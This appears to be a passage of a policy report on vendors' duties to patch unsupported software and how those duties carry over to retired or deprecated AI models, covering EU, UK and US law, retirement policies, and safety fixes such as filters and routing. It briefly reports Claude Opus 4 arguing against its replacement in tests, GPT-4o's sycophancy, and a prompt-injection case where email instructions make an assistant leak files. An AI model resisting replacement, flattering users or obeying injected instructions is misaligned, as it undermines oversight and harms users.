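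These results support helping people install patches rather than making vendors pay for every loss. They apply only loosely to the WannaCry case, because Microsoft had finished the XP patch months before the attack and the question was who should get it. The models also measure a policy's total costs and benefits, not what a vendor morally owes to a particular patient whose hospital lost its computers.

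### Four possible duties

A vendor might have any of four duties to people who still use an old version: to warn them, to release a fix it has already made, to let others repair the product, or to write a new fix. These duties differ so much in cost that a vendor could owe one without owing the others.

A duty to warn is the easiest to defend, because warnings take little effort and encourage people to upgrade. Leaders should tell users about the risks of an unsupported system "long before support ends", according to the code of ethics of the computing society ACM (2018). They should also look for alternatives to ending support and, if those are too risky or impractical, help users move to another system. Under the code, they have added responsibility for systems that become part of society's infrastructure, such as healthcare systems.

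Vendors should keep issuing warnings after support ends. When a vendor fixes a flaw in a supported version, it should say whether the flaw also affects older ones, so that their owners can disconnect a machine or block the vulnerable feature. Otherwise, attackers can learn about the flaw from the patch while owners of the old version don't know they are at risk. But a warning is of limited use to an owner who can neither upgrade nor isolate the machine, and it does little to protect other people's machines that the owner's machine might infect.

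A vendor has a stronger duty to release a fix it has already made than to write a new one, because most of the work is done. Tufekci thought that, "at a minimum", Microsoft should have given its March 2017 patch to all users. The best objection is that paying customers fund such patches. If everyone gets them free on the same day, fewer organisations will pay, and the vendor may stop writing them.

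A delay could answer much of that objection. The vendor could sell a patch at first, then release it to everyone once attackers are using the flaw or an exploit is public. Under this rule, Microsoft would have released the XP patch by 14 April 2017, when the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, and the Windows 7 browser patch in February 2020. Organisations would still have a reason to pay, since they would get patches earlier and also get the many that never become urgent. The vendor could warn other users that it had not tested the patch on machines like theirs. Microsoft already comes close to doing this for most home users of Windows 10, who can enrol in its update programme for free if they know about it.

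A vendor that won't repair a product could let others repair it. In the speech published by Kill Screen, Geer argued that a company that abandons a program should have to publish its source code, just as the owner of an abandoned car eventually loses the right to it. Jeremiah Grossman, an executive at the security company SentinelOne, told Roberts that Microsoft had done all anyone could reasonably expect. But Grossman also thought governments might compel vendors to release the code of retired products, particularly those in critical use. Roberts suggested paying outsiders to find and fix flaws in the old code.

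Publishing the code would help attackers too. Geer had made the proposal before, and one reader commenting on LWN's post *Geer (2013)* predicted that attackers would have the easier job and stay ahead for some time, perhaps for the rest of XP's useful life. Newer versions of Windows contain some of XP's code, so publishing it could expose their users as well. Even if the code were open, people might not install the repairs; the same reader pointed out that many people run obsolete versions of open-source programs.

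Vendors can allow repairs without publishing all their code. They could avoid obstructing outside patches such as 0patch's, or give the code to a trusted repairer under a confidentiality agreement. The case for allowing repairs is strongest when a manufacturer refuses to fix a device that can't run any newer software, as D-Link did with its old gateways.

The duty to write a new fix is the hardest to justify, because the work takes engineers away from other tasks and may have to be repeated. The duty is most plausible when a flaw is wormable, many vulnerable machines remain, an attack seems likely and the vendor can still make a reliable patch. BlueKeep met these conditions in 2019. The vendor has a much better case for refusing if the flaw endangers only owners who were clearly warned and could upgrade cheaply.

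A duty on vendors doesn't help once the vendor has disappeared. Bellovin suggests that taxpayers could pay for repairs, or a fund could, like the US Superfund, which pays to clean up toxic waste. A tax on software or connected devices might finance the fund. The repairers would need the source code, its documentation and the tools to build the program, so each company would have to deposit these with an independent holder while it was still in business.

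## What the law requires of vendors and AI developers

No general law in the EU, the UK or the United States requires makers to patch a product for as long as people use it. EU law comes closest. From December 2027, makers must fix security flaws in new products for a support period that they choose within legal limits. Since September 2026, they have also had to report certain attacks, even on products they no longer support.

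These duties are binding law. The European Commission's published guidance on them is only its interpretation, and a court could disagree. Much of the detail on AI models comes from voluntary codes.

### How long EU support must last

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), better known as the Cyber Resilience Act, covers hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU and that can connect to a device or network. This includes phones, routers, operating systems and most apps. Medical devices have their own safety law, so the Act would not cover hospital scanners like those that ran Windows XP during the WannaCry attack.

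Under Article 13(8), the manufacturer sets a support period that reflects how long it expects people to use the product. It has to consider what users can reasonably expect, what the product is for and any EU law on the product's lifetime. It may also consider how long competitors support similar products and how long its suppliers will support the main components.

The support period must be at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time. The Act's preamble gives the example of a contact-tracing app that is useful only during a pandemic. It also names operating systems, routers and industrial controls as products that often last longer than five years and need longer support.

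The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), which do not represent the Commission's official position, add that the support period does not have to equal the expected period of use. The maker of a controller that will run for 25 years might therefore be able to justify a shorter support period. It must record its reasons, and national authorities can ask to see them. If support periods for a type of product are generally too short, the Commission can set a higher minimum.

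At the time of purchase, buyers must be able to see the month and year when support ends. A company like PaperCut, which publishes no calendar of support dates, would have to announce end dates for new products in the EU.

During the support period, makers must provide security updates for free, unless a business buyer of a custom-made product has agreed otherwise. They can charge for patches afterwards, as Microsoft does with Extended Security Updates. They must also keep each update available for at least ten years after its release, or until support ends if that is later, so someone who resets an old router will often be able to reinstall its fixes long after support has ended.

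Makers don't have to patch every flaw, even during the support period. The European Commission gives the example of faulty code that a router contains but never runs. The maker can document the flaw and remove the code in the next regular release. If a very dangerous flaw has no adequate remedy, the maker may have to recall the product, though the Commission expects this to be rare.

Article 13(10) lets a software maker patch only its newest version if users of older versions can upgrade for free and don't have to pay for other changes, such as new hardware. Windows 11 would meet this condition for PCs that can run it, but not for those that lack the required security component. Under the same rule, Apple could have told iPhone 16 owners to install iOS 26 instead of patching iOS 18 for them, but it would have had to keep patching iOS 18 for phones that couldn't run anything newer until their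 support period ended. These examples are hypothetical because the Act's patching duties do not yet apply to any product.

### Products already on the market

The main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Products that reached the EU market before then are exempt from these duties unless someone substantially modifies the product later. Windows XP, Windows 10 and D-Link's abandoned gateways are therefore exempt from the patching duty.

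The Commission's FAQs illustrate the rule with a smart TV that goes on the market in mid-2027. If a 2028 update fixes a bug that crashes apps, the TV stays exempt. But if a 2029 update lets the TV control other devices in the home, the maker has substantially modified it and must bring it into compliance.

The Commission's final guidance of July 2026 is more lenient. It does not require a maker to bring a whole pre-2027 product into compliance after a substantial modification, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The guidance is newer and the Commission formally adopted it, so it probably better indicates how authorities will apply the rule.

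An emergency patch would rarely count as a substantial modification. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that updates usually don't count if they neither change the product's purpose nor introduce new security risks. So a vendor can normally release a free fix for an exempt product without taking on the Act's other duties. If every late patch triggered those duties, vendors would have a strong reason not to release any.

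The date a product counts as reaching the market depends on its type. Each physical unit counts separately, so a router made in 2028 has to comply even if its design dates from 2025. Downloadable software counts from the day the maker first offers that version. The European Commission reasons in a draft of its *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) that the maker has in effect produced "a virtually infinite number of copies" at that moment. If a company first offers a program in November 2027, the Act does not require it to patch that version, even for somebody who buys it in 2029.

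### Reporting attacks after support ends

The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and apply to old products too. When a maker learns that attackers have exploited a flaw in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. More details are due within 72 hours, and a final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. ENISA's reporting website does not yet record when a maker learned of such an attack, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide, so makers need their own records to prove they met the deadline.

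The maker must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. If it fails to do so in time, the response team can tell them instead.

These duties continue after support ends, as Addleshaw Goddard notes, although the duty to handle vulnerabilities does not. The Commission accepts in its FAQs that the maker of an old product may no longer have the staff or tools to investigate an attack. The maker still has to report the attack but doesn't have to fix the flaw.

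If Microsoft found reliable evidence that attackers were exploiting a new flaw in Windows XP, it would apparently have to warn XP users in the EU, but it could decline to patch XP. This makes part of the moral duty to warn legally binding. However, the legal duty does not cover flaws that researchers have found but attackers haven't exploited. Makers also need not report attacks they knew about before 11 September 2026.

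Companies that break the patching or reporting rules face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Small companies are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

### Liability for a missing update

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which EU countries implement through national law, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the maker was negligent. The European Commission explains that a maker can be liable for a defect that arises because it did not issue an update, although the directive does not require makers to issue updates.

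The directive treats software as a product whether it runs on the owner's device or in the cloud, and its preamble mentions AI systems. Only individuals can seek compensation, which covers death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. After an attack like WannaCry, an injured patient might have a claim, but a hospital could not recover the cost of cancelled appointments under the directive.

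A maker can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. Article 11 removes this defence if the product became defective because it lacked an update necessary for safety and the maker had control over supplying that update. Being able to supply updates counts as control. A maker is in a much better position if it released the update and the owner didn't install it.

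The directive does not limit this liability to the support period. The right to compensation generally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for some injuries that are slow to appear, so a maker could face a claim years after it stopped issuing patches. A clearly announced end-of-support date might affect how much safety the public could still expect, but the maker cannot exclude its liability by contract. Nobody yet knows how courts will balance these points.

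### British and American rules

The UK's product security regime took effect on 29 April 2024. It requires makers of consumer connected devices, such as phones and smart TVs, to publish the minimum period during which they will provide security updates. Makers can extend this period but not shorten it. Shops may sell a device only with a statement of compliance that includes the period. The law does not set a minimum length, so it helps buyers compare products but does little for someone whose device's support period has ended. Most laptops and desktop computers are exempt.

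In the United States, a seller's duties after a sale come mainly from state courts. Many judges consult the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a 1998 summary by a body of lawyers and judges called the American Law Institute. The summary is not law, and the rules differ by state.

Under the Restatement, a seller should warn customers after a sale if a reasonable company would do so. Four conditions have to hold:

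1. The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk.
2. The seller can identify the people at risk, who probably don't know about it.
3. A warning can reach those people, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the cost of the warning.

The end of support does not automatically end a vendor's duty to warn. The duty to recall a product is much narrower, arising only if a government orders the recall under a statute or regulation, or if the seller starts a recall voluntarily and handles it carelessly. American courts are therefore unlikely to order a vendor to write a patch for an old product, though they might hold it liable for failing to warn.

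Product liability rules were made for physical products that injure people or damage property. They generally don't cover purely financial losses, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability case proceed against the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI, treating the app as a product for claims about its design.

### A flaw found in year six

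Suppose a company puts a home router on the EU market in January 2028 and promises support until January 2033. In June 2033, a researcher finds a flaw that lets strangers take control of the router. The table shows what EU rules would require of the company and, for comparison, what British and American rules would require if it had sold the same router in those countries.

| Rules | Must the company patch it? | Must it warn owners? | Could owners claim compensation? |
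|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Not if five years was a lawful period | Yes, once it knows of attacks | The Act itself provides none |
| EU Product Liability Directive | No | No | Possibly, until January 2038 |
| UK device rules | No | No | No |
| US common law | Very unlikely | Possibly | Possibly, if the lack of a warning led to an injury |

The company's choice of five years is open to challenge, because the Act names routers as products that people often use for longer. If an authority found that the period was too short from the start, it could demand corrective action, and the company could face a fine.

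Even if the support period was lawful, Article 57 also lets authorities order measures against a product that complies with the Act but poses both a significant cybersecurity risk and another risk, such as one to people's health. The article doesn't mention the end of support as a limit, so it might allow an authority to demand a fix in year six, though no authority has tested this.

Now suppose attackers use the flaw to erase a family's photos. The flaw was probably in the router from the beginning, so the family might not need to argue that an update was missing. The company could defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the flaw with the scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product. That would be difficult if an ordinary security test could have found the flaw.

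The company might also give its source code to another firm willing to maintain the router. According to the Act's preamble, makers should consider doing this or publishing the code when support ends. This resembles Dan Geer's proposal for abandoned software, except that the company can decline.

### Hosted models, weights and open-source releases

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to software that users run on their own devices. It therefore normally doesn't cover a chatbot that people use only through a website, but it does cover a chatbot app that they install on a phone. The Act also covers remote processing that the app needs for one of its functions, if the app's maker designed that processing or was responsible for designing it.

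If an AI company offers its own phone app, the Act would probably cover the hosted model behind it. If an unrelated company builds an app on the same model, that company is responsible for its app, but the model probably isn't part of the product. Whether the law requires fixes for a hosted model may therefore depend on how people reach it.

Downloadable weights are harder to classify. The Act defines software as computer code, which the European Commission's draft guidance describes as either instructions that a processor executes directly or source code in a programming language. A file of weights contains numbers and doesn't clearly fit either description. If a company supplies the weights with a program that runs them, the package contains software and the weights are plausibly part of the product. Orrick reports that the Commission may issue separate guidance on how the Act and the EU's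 AI law interact.

The main duties don't apply to free and open-source software if its publisher doesn't make money from it. According to Orrick, a free release can still count as commercial if the publisher uses it to make money from other services, or requires users' personal data for purposes unrelated to improving the software. The licence must also let everyone use, change and redistribute the software freely. Some open-weight licences restrict who may use a model or for what purpose, so models released under them may not qualify as open source.

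The Act deals only with cybersecurity, so it also doesn't cover many failures of AI models. If hidden instructions in an email can make an AI assistant send private files to an attacker, that seems to count as a vulnerability under the Act. But the Act usually doesn't require anyone to fix a model that gives its user dangerous medical advice, even though that is a serious fault.

The Product Liability Directive is broader in this respect, because liability depends on the harm rather than the type of flaw. It also covers hosted software directly. Its rule on missing updates suits hosted models better than downloadable weights, which the developer can't update on other people's computers. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable for that product.

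### What the EU AI Act requires over a model's lifetime

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released on or after that date. Developers of models released earlier have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, permanently exempts most old products from its main duties.

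Most of the AI Act's rules for these models concern information. Developers must keep technical documentation up to date, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties, but not from the rules on copyright and training data. None of these rules requires a developer to correct an old model's behaviour.

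The AI Act sets extra requirements for models with systemic risk, meaning those whose capabilities could cause serious harm on a large scale. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Open-source models with systemic risk are not exempt.

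The AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risks comes closest to requiring safety fixes for old AI models. The Act doesn't tie this duty to a support period, and the duty covers risks from a model's use as well as its development. But it applies to few models and only to large-scale dangers. It is also unclear how long a developer must keep acting after it stops offering model weights that other people still share.

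The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concerns about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to mitigate it. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Withdrawal would work well for a hosted model but would not remove weights that people had already downloaded.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the AI Act. It is voluntary, but developers that don't follow it must show another way that they meet their legal duties. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Under that chapter, signatories agree to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, monitor the model after release, and update their safety report if they have reason to doubt its conclusions.

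For their most capable models, signatories also agree to update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. The six-month schedule will usually no longer cover an older version once its developer has released better ones, but new evidence that the older version is dangerous should still prompt a review.

The AI Act will also require providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose job applicants, to monitor the systems throughout their lifetime and correct any that break the rules. These duties don't apply yet. If such a system is also a product under the Cyber Resilience Act, meeting that Act's security requirements will generally satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity rules.

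### The UK code on AI cyber security

The UK government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards organisation, issued a technical specification based on it that April. Both use "shall" for many requirements, but the requirements bind only organisations that choose to follow them or agree to do so in a contract.

The code expects developers to provide security updates where possible and to notify the organisations that operate their AI systems, which then pass the updates on to users. Developers should also plan how to reduce the risk when they cannot provide an update. This applies especially to weaknesses in a model's weights, which are hard to patch. The developer might instead restrict what the system can do or advise operators to stop using it.

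Under the code, developers should treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat their security tests, since a change that removes one weakness can introduce another. The code does not specify how many years updates should continue, so developers can follow it and still decide when to stop.

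## When an AI model version counts as unsupported

A developer that stops supporting a hosted AI model usually switches it off. A company whose program relies on the model normally finds out at once, because its requests start to fail. Windows XP, by contrast, kept working after its support ended.

Some old versions stay in use, though. Developers keep serving a model for weeks or months after announcing its withdrawal, and occasionally bring back one they have withdrawn. Cloud companies may sell a model for longer than its developer does. Developers also can't switch off copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

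### How long hosted models last

A developer first deprecates a hosted model, which here means announcing its withdrawal, and later retires it. Most affected customers are businesses whose own programs send requests to the model through an interface called an API.

Under its *Model deprecations* policy, Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It gave about six months' notice for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3, but only 60 to 62 days in all five of its 2026 announcements. The eight models it retired in 2026 had lasted between 12 and 25 months, judging by the dates in their names.

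OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, and at least three for specialised variants. Preview models may get only about two weeks. But in October 2026 the company gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which look like generally available models. One customer complained on the OpenAI community forum that the shutdown came "without required notice".

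OpenAI has generally kept its models for longer than Anthropic has. GPT-5 will have lasted 16 months when it shuts down on 11 December 2026. OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed a shutdown date of 23 October 2026 for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, about 40 months after its release.

Google has been harder to predict. Google Cloud kept both versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro available for exactly a year and Gemini 2.0 Flash for about 16 months. On 18 September 2026, Google told developers that its Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would stay available "until further notice". On 2 November, 45 days later, it announced that it would withdraw Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash on 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

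Requests to those two models still work, but Google sends them to a newer model and charges the newer model's price. A program written for Gemini 2.5 Pro now gets its answers from Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 3.7 Flash came out on 13 August 2026, and eight weeks later Google was already sending requests for it to 3.8 Flash. This amounts to a forced upgrade, which Microsoft could not have imposed on owners of XP machines. Nobody stays on the old model, but a program tested with one model may behave differently with another.

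Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to many developers' models through a service called Bedrock, and it sets its own retirement dates. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet on its own platform in July 2025. Sixteen months after that, on 27 November 2026, was the model's scheduled last day in AWS's Canadian region, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, but AWS still serves it and plans to do so until April 2027.

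| Company | Notice before a model stops | Typical lifetime | What happens to later requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | 12 to 25 months | They fail |
| OpenAI | At least six months, three months or about two weeks, depending on the model | 16 to 40 months for the main text models | They fail, though some customers can pay for dedicated capacity |
| Google | Varies: 29 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Mostly 12 to 17 months, but about two for some 2026 models | They fail or go to a newer model |
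| AWS (Bedrock) | Usually six months, 45 days for some newer models | At least 12 months for models launched before 7 September 2026 | They fail, unless the customer has a private arrangement with the developer |

AWS's terms for older models on Bedrock partly resemble paid extended support. After at least three months' warning, a model can enter "public extended access", when existing customers may keep using it but should expect to pay a higher price set by the model's developer. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that price was $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, according to Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Bedrock customers pay the higher price only to keep the model running, whereas companies that buy Extended Security Updates for Windows 10 get patches for a system that would run anyway.

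### No promise of safety fixes

None of these retirement policies promises safety fixes for a model between its deprecation and its retirement. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used the word "legacy" for a model that no longer receives updates. But Anthropic's December 2026 table lists no model as legacy and describes a deprecated model only as functional but no longer recommended. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic still warned customers that deprecated models were likely to be "less reliable" than active ones, without explaining whether it meant more interruptions or worse answers.

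OpenAI's policy allows the company to retire a model with less notice if a serious safety problem turns up. The policy doesn't mention repairing the model. Retirement is a reasonable choice for a company that can withdraw a model from everyone at once, although customers then have to find a replacement quickly.

Developers may keep working on deprecated models even though they haven't promised to. They control the computers that run the models, so they can tighten a filter around a deprecated model without telling anyone, and EU law may require them to act on large-scale risks from the most capable models. But a customer who keeps using a deprecated model can't count on any particular fix, so deprecation is the closest equivalent to the end of support.

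### Claude Opus 3 after retirement

Anthropic released Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and retired it on 5 January 2026. Retirement normally ends all access, but Anthropic kept Opus 3 on claude.ai for all paid subscribers and offered API access on request. Anthropic said in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it would grant those requests "liberally".

The company chose Opus 3 because many users and researchers were fond of its character and found it interesting to study. The company has not promised to do the same for other models. Serving them all would be expensive, since the cost rises roughly in proportion to their number.

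Opus 3 is thus a retired model that people still use, but it differs greatly from an abandoned copy of XP because Anthropic runs every copy it offers, can see the requests and can withdraw the model again. Anthropic promised continued access in its announcement but did not mention safety updates, so subscribers have no commitment that it will maintain the model.

The decision followed a broader promise in Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic also said it would interview each model before retirement and record any preferences that appear in its answers, without promising to act on them. Its stated reasons are that users value particular models, researchers want to compare old and new ones, and models might conceivably have interests of their own.

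Anthropic also thinks retirement can create a safety risk. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against its replacement, mostly by ethical means. When the scenario left it no other options, it behaved in ways the company found concerning. Preserving the weights might make retirement less likely to provoke such behaviour, but it does not keep a model supported. A stored file can't harm anyone until somebody runs it, and Anthropic has not said it will update the stored files.

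### Where old versions stay in use

An old model can remain in use in five main situations, and they differ in who could still fix it.

| Situation | Example | Who can still change the model | Who knows it is in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer has deprecated it but still serves it | Claude Opus 4.5, until 22 January 2027 | The developer | The developer and its customers |
| A customer has fixed the version in place | The August 2024 release of GPT-4o | The developer, though the customer wants no changes | The developer and the customer, but often not the customer's own users |
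| The developer has made a retired model available again | Claude Opus 3 | The developer | The developer and the people using it |
| Somebody has downloaded the weights | Llama 3 8B on a company's own server | Whoever holds the copy | Often only the holder |
| Somebody has built another model from the weights | A company's customised version of Qwen | Whoever built it or holds a copy | Often only the builder and its users, who may not know which model it came from |

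The developer of a hosted model knows a lot about who depends on it. Anthropic and OpenAI email customers who are actively using a model that is about to be retired, and Anthropic lets them download a record of their use of each model. Microsoft had no comparable list of Windows XP owners. Email notice is less reliable for customers who get the model through another company. Anthropic advises people who use Claude through a cloud platform to check the retirement dates themselves instead of waiting for an email.

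Customers pin a model version, meaning they request that specific version by name, so that its behaviour doesn't change. For example, a request for the August 2024 release of GPT-4o should always go to that release. Customers can instead use a general name that switches to the newest stable version, like the automatically updated names that Google Cloud offers. Pinning makes safety fixes awkward, because customers pin a version to avoid changes to its weights. It also lasts only as long as the operator allows, as users of Gemini 3.7 Flash found.

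GPT-4o shows that a model can be retired for some customers while others can still use it. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT when GPT-5 launched, then restored it after some paying subscribers objected. It retired the model from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, as OpenAI (2026) had announced two weeks earlier. Business and education customers kept it in their customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI. Programmers can still use two releases of the model through the API until 14 January 2027, and some may be able to buy dedicated capacity after that.

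Downloaded weights are the closest match to Windows XP. AWS plans to stop serving Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on 30 March 2027. After that, its customers can still download the model and run it on their own computers, and neither AWS nor Meta can prevent them. One user of the OpenAI forum asked the company to release the weights of Sora 2, its video model, before shutting it down in September 2026. Publishing the weights would have let people keep the model indefinitely, and OpenAI could not have withdrawn it.

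Models built from other models are harder still to keep track of. A company can fine-tune a model by training it further on the company's own examples, and the result usually keeps much of the original's behaviour. A version fine-tuned on OpenAI's platform shuts down on the same day as the original. A version made from downloaded weights remains usable whatever happens to the original, but a corrected release from the original developer doesn't repair it. Device makers had the same difficulty with copied TCP/IP code, whose flaws could remain in a product after the original programmers had fixed them.

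### Evidence that people still use old open-weight models

Nobody can count the old open-weight models in use, because people can run copies on private servers without the developer knowing. The evidence is indirect, and some of it is weak.

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, hosted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen, the open-weight family of the Chinese company Alibaba. A fix to Qwen might have to reach each of these models separately. The figure doesn't show how many of them are old or whether anyone runs them, and many are probably experiments that their makers uploaded once and forgot.

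Download counts can also misrepresent how much a model is used. A hospital might download a model once and run it for five years, while an automated test at a software company might download the same file every night and add far more to the count. How often companies replace the models they run is harder to observe, since they have no general duty to publish it.

The models AWS still sells are better evidence of demand. In autumn 2026 it was still serving Llama 3 from 2024 and Mistral 7B from 2023, both in several parts of the world. It had removed several later Llama models in July, so it wasn't keeping every model by default. Serving a model costs money, so AWS presumably still had customers for these two. Its list doesn't show how many customers there were, and it leaves out everyone who runs the weights privately.

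In April 2026 the chairs of two US House committees began investigating American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They wrote first to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). Their November report warned that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

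That warning is a prediction, and the chairs had a reason to stress the difficulty, since they want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Customers of hosted models regularly have to switch within two or three months, which suggests that replacing one known model in one program need not take years. It could plausibly take years for a large company with many copies, which would have to find them all, including any inside products it bought from other firms, and rebuild whatever its staff had trained from them.

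### Why users stay

Businesses often stay with an old model because they have already tested it. A company may spend weeks adjusting its prompts, the written instructions it sends to a model, until the answers come back in the right form. A newer model may be better at most tasks but handle those prompts worse. Anthropic and OpenAI advise customers to compare the old and new models on their own tasks before switching, which takes time even when the new model works well.

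In the Google forum thread *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, one developer wrote that an old preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the only model that reliably did one simple task in their app. They said Gemini 3 Flash made up answers 90% of the time and Gemini 3.1 would have cost too much. Google still shut the old preview down on 31 March 2026. One complaint about one task can't show that the newer models were worse in general, but it does explain why a customer might reasonably refuse an upgrade that most people would welcome.

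Developers and cloud companies may charge more for an old model as its retirement approaches, which gives customers a reason to leave. Someone who runs downloaded weights doesn't face that pressure, because the model costs no more to run than before, and replacing it would mean paying for new tests and perhaps for more powerful computers.

Researchers need old versions to repeat their experiments. If a team publishes a finding about a hosted model and the developer then retires the model, nobody else can check the result on it. In October 2026, somebody on the OpenAI forum was looking for archived answers from a 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Saved answers let a researcher recheck an old analysis, but they can't show how the model would have responded to a new question. An old version is useful for this research because it is unchanged, and its faults may be what the researcher wants to study.

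Other people are attached to a particular model. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement from ChatGPT, it said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Fortune (2026) estimated this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. Some of them treated GPT-4o as a companion, and one wrote that other models merely said "I love you" while GPT-4o "made me feel it".

OpenAI had given its newer models more safeguards, partly to discourage relationships of this kind, and some users disliked the newer models for that reason. Critics had long accused GPT-4o of sycophancy, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. VentureBeat reported one critic's argument that the campaign to save GPT-4o was itself evidence that the model was unsafe, because it pleased people so well that they resisted its retirement. That goes too far as a general rule, since many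 subscribers simply preferred GPT-4o for creative work. But some people did stay with GPT-4o for the behaviour that a safety fix would have removed. Microsoft never had this problem with XP, since nobody stayed on it for the flaw in its file sharing.

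## What a safety fix for an old model can consist of

A safety fix is any measure taken after a model version is released that reduces the harm from it. A developer can change the system around the model, change the model itself, or warn people about it and withdraw it. A model's bad behaviour rarely comes from one identifiable place, so these fixes are harder to target and test than a software patch.

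### How far the comparison with a patch holds

A good software patch removes a known fault without changing the rest of the program. The vendor can test it and send the same file to everyone. In the earlier example of the 512-byte message, a programmer adds a length check and sends an overlong message to confirm that Windows rejects it. The change is unlikely to break unrelated features such as printing.

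Suppose instead that a model explains how to make a weapon whenever somebody presents the request as a scene in a play. No single weight causes this, and the weights involved also help the model write harmless plays. Researchers can find a refusal direction, a pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing a request, but it does not reliably show what has gone wrong. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) examined public models fine-tuned from the same originals. In one family of small Llama models, the similarity between a fine-tuned model's refusal direction and the original's ranged from 0.18 to 1.00, where 1 means identical. Some models had become much worse even though their refusal direction had barely changed.

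Testing also gives weaker assurance. People can phrase a harmful request in more ways than anyone can test, and a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Tests can therefore estimate how often a fix works, but they cannot show that the fault is gone.

The operator of a hosted model can apply a fix for all users at once, but a fix for downloaded weights helps only where somebody installs it.

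### Filters and routing

A filter is a separate program, often a small AI model, that checks a user's prompt before the main model receives it or the answer before the user sees it. One filter can protect several model versions. But it does not fix the main model, so anyone who gets past the filter can still exploit the fault, as with a firewall in front of an unpatched computer.

Routing goes further by passing some messages to a different model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in ChatGPT. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those in which a user shows signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking. This would happen "regardless of which model a person first selected". Reasoning models spend longer thinking before they answer, and OpenAI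 said they followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests.

Later that month, users noticed that other models were answering messages they had sent to GPT-4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on 27 September that OpenAI had begun testing the system. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Turley said that routing worked one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked". He described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which The Decoder noted was much broader than acute distress.

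Many paying users were furious that they could not turn the routing off or easily tell when it happened, as Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. One user called the menu for choosing a model "basically UI theater". The petition *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model* complained that GPT-5 was answering under GPT-4o's name. Another, *Bring Back Full Creative Freedom in ChatGPT*, said its supporters wanted an opt-out for adults and notice when a switch occurred, but did not want OpenAI to remove the safeguards.

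OpenAI evidently labelled at least some of the switches later, because users described answers marked as retried with a GPT-5.1 model. By then users were also complaining about what triggered the router. The Decoder listed venting about work, harmless romantic language and fictional violence in Dungeons & Dragons games as triggers.

Some false alarms are unavoidable when real emergencies are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of every 100,000 messages come from someone in danger. A router that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others will divert 95 messages from people in danger and 999 from people who are not, so more than nine in ten of the diverted messages will be false alarms.

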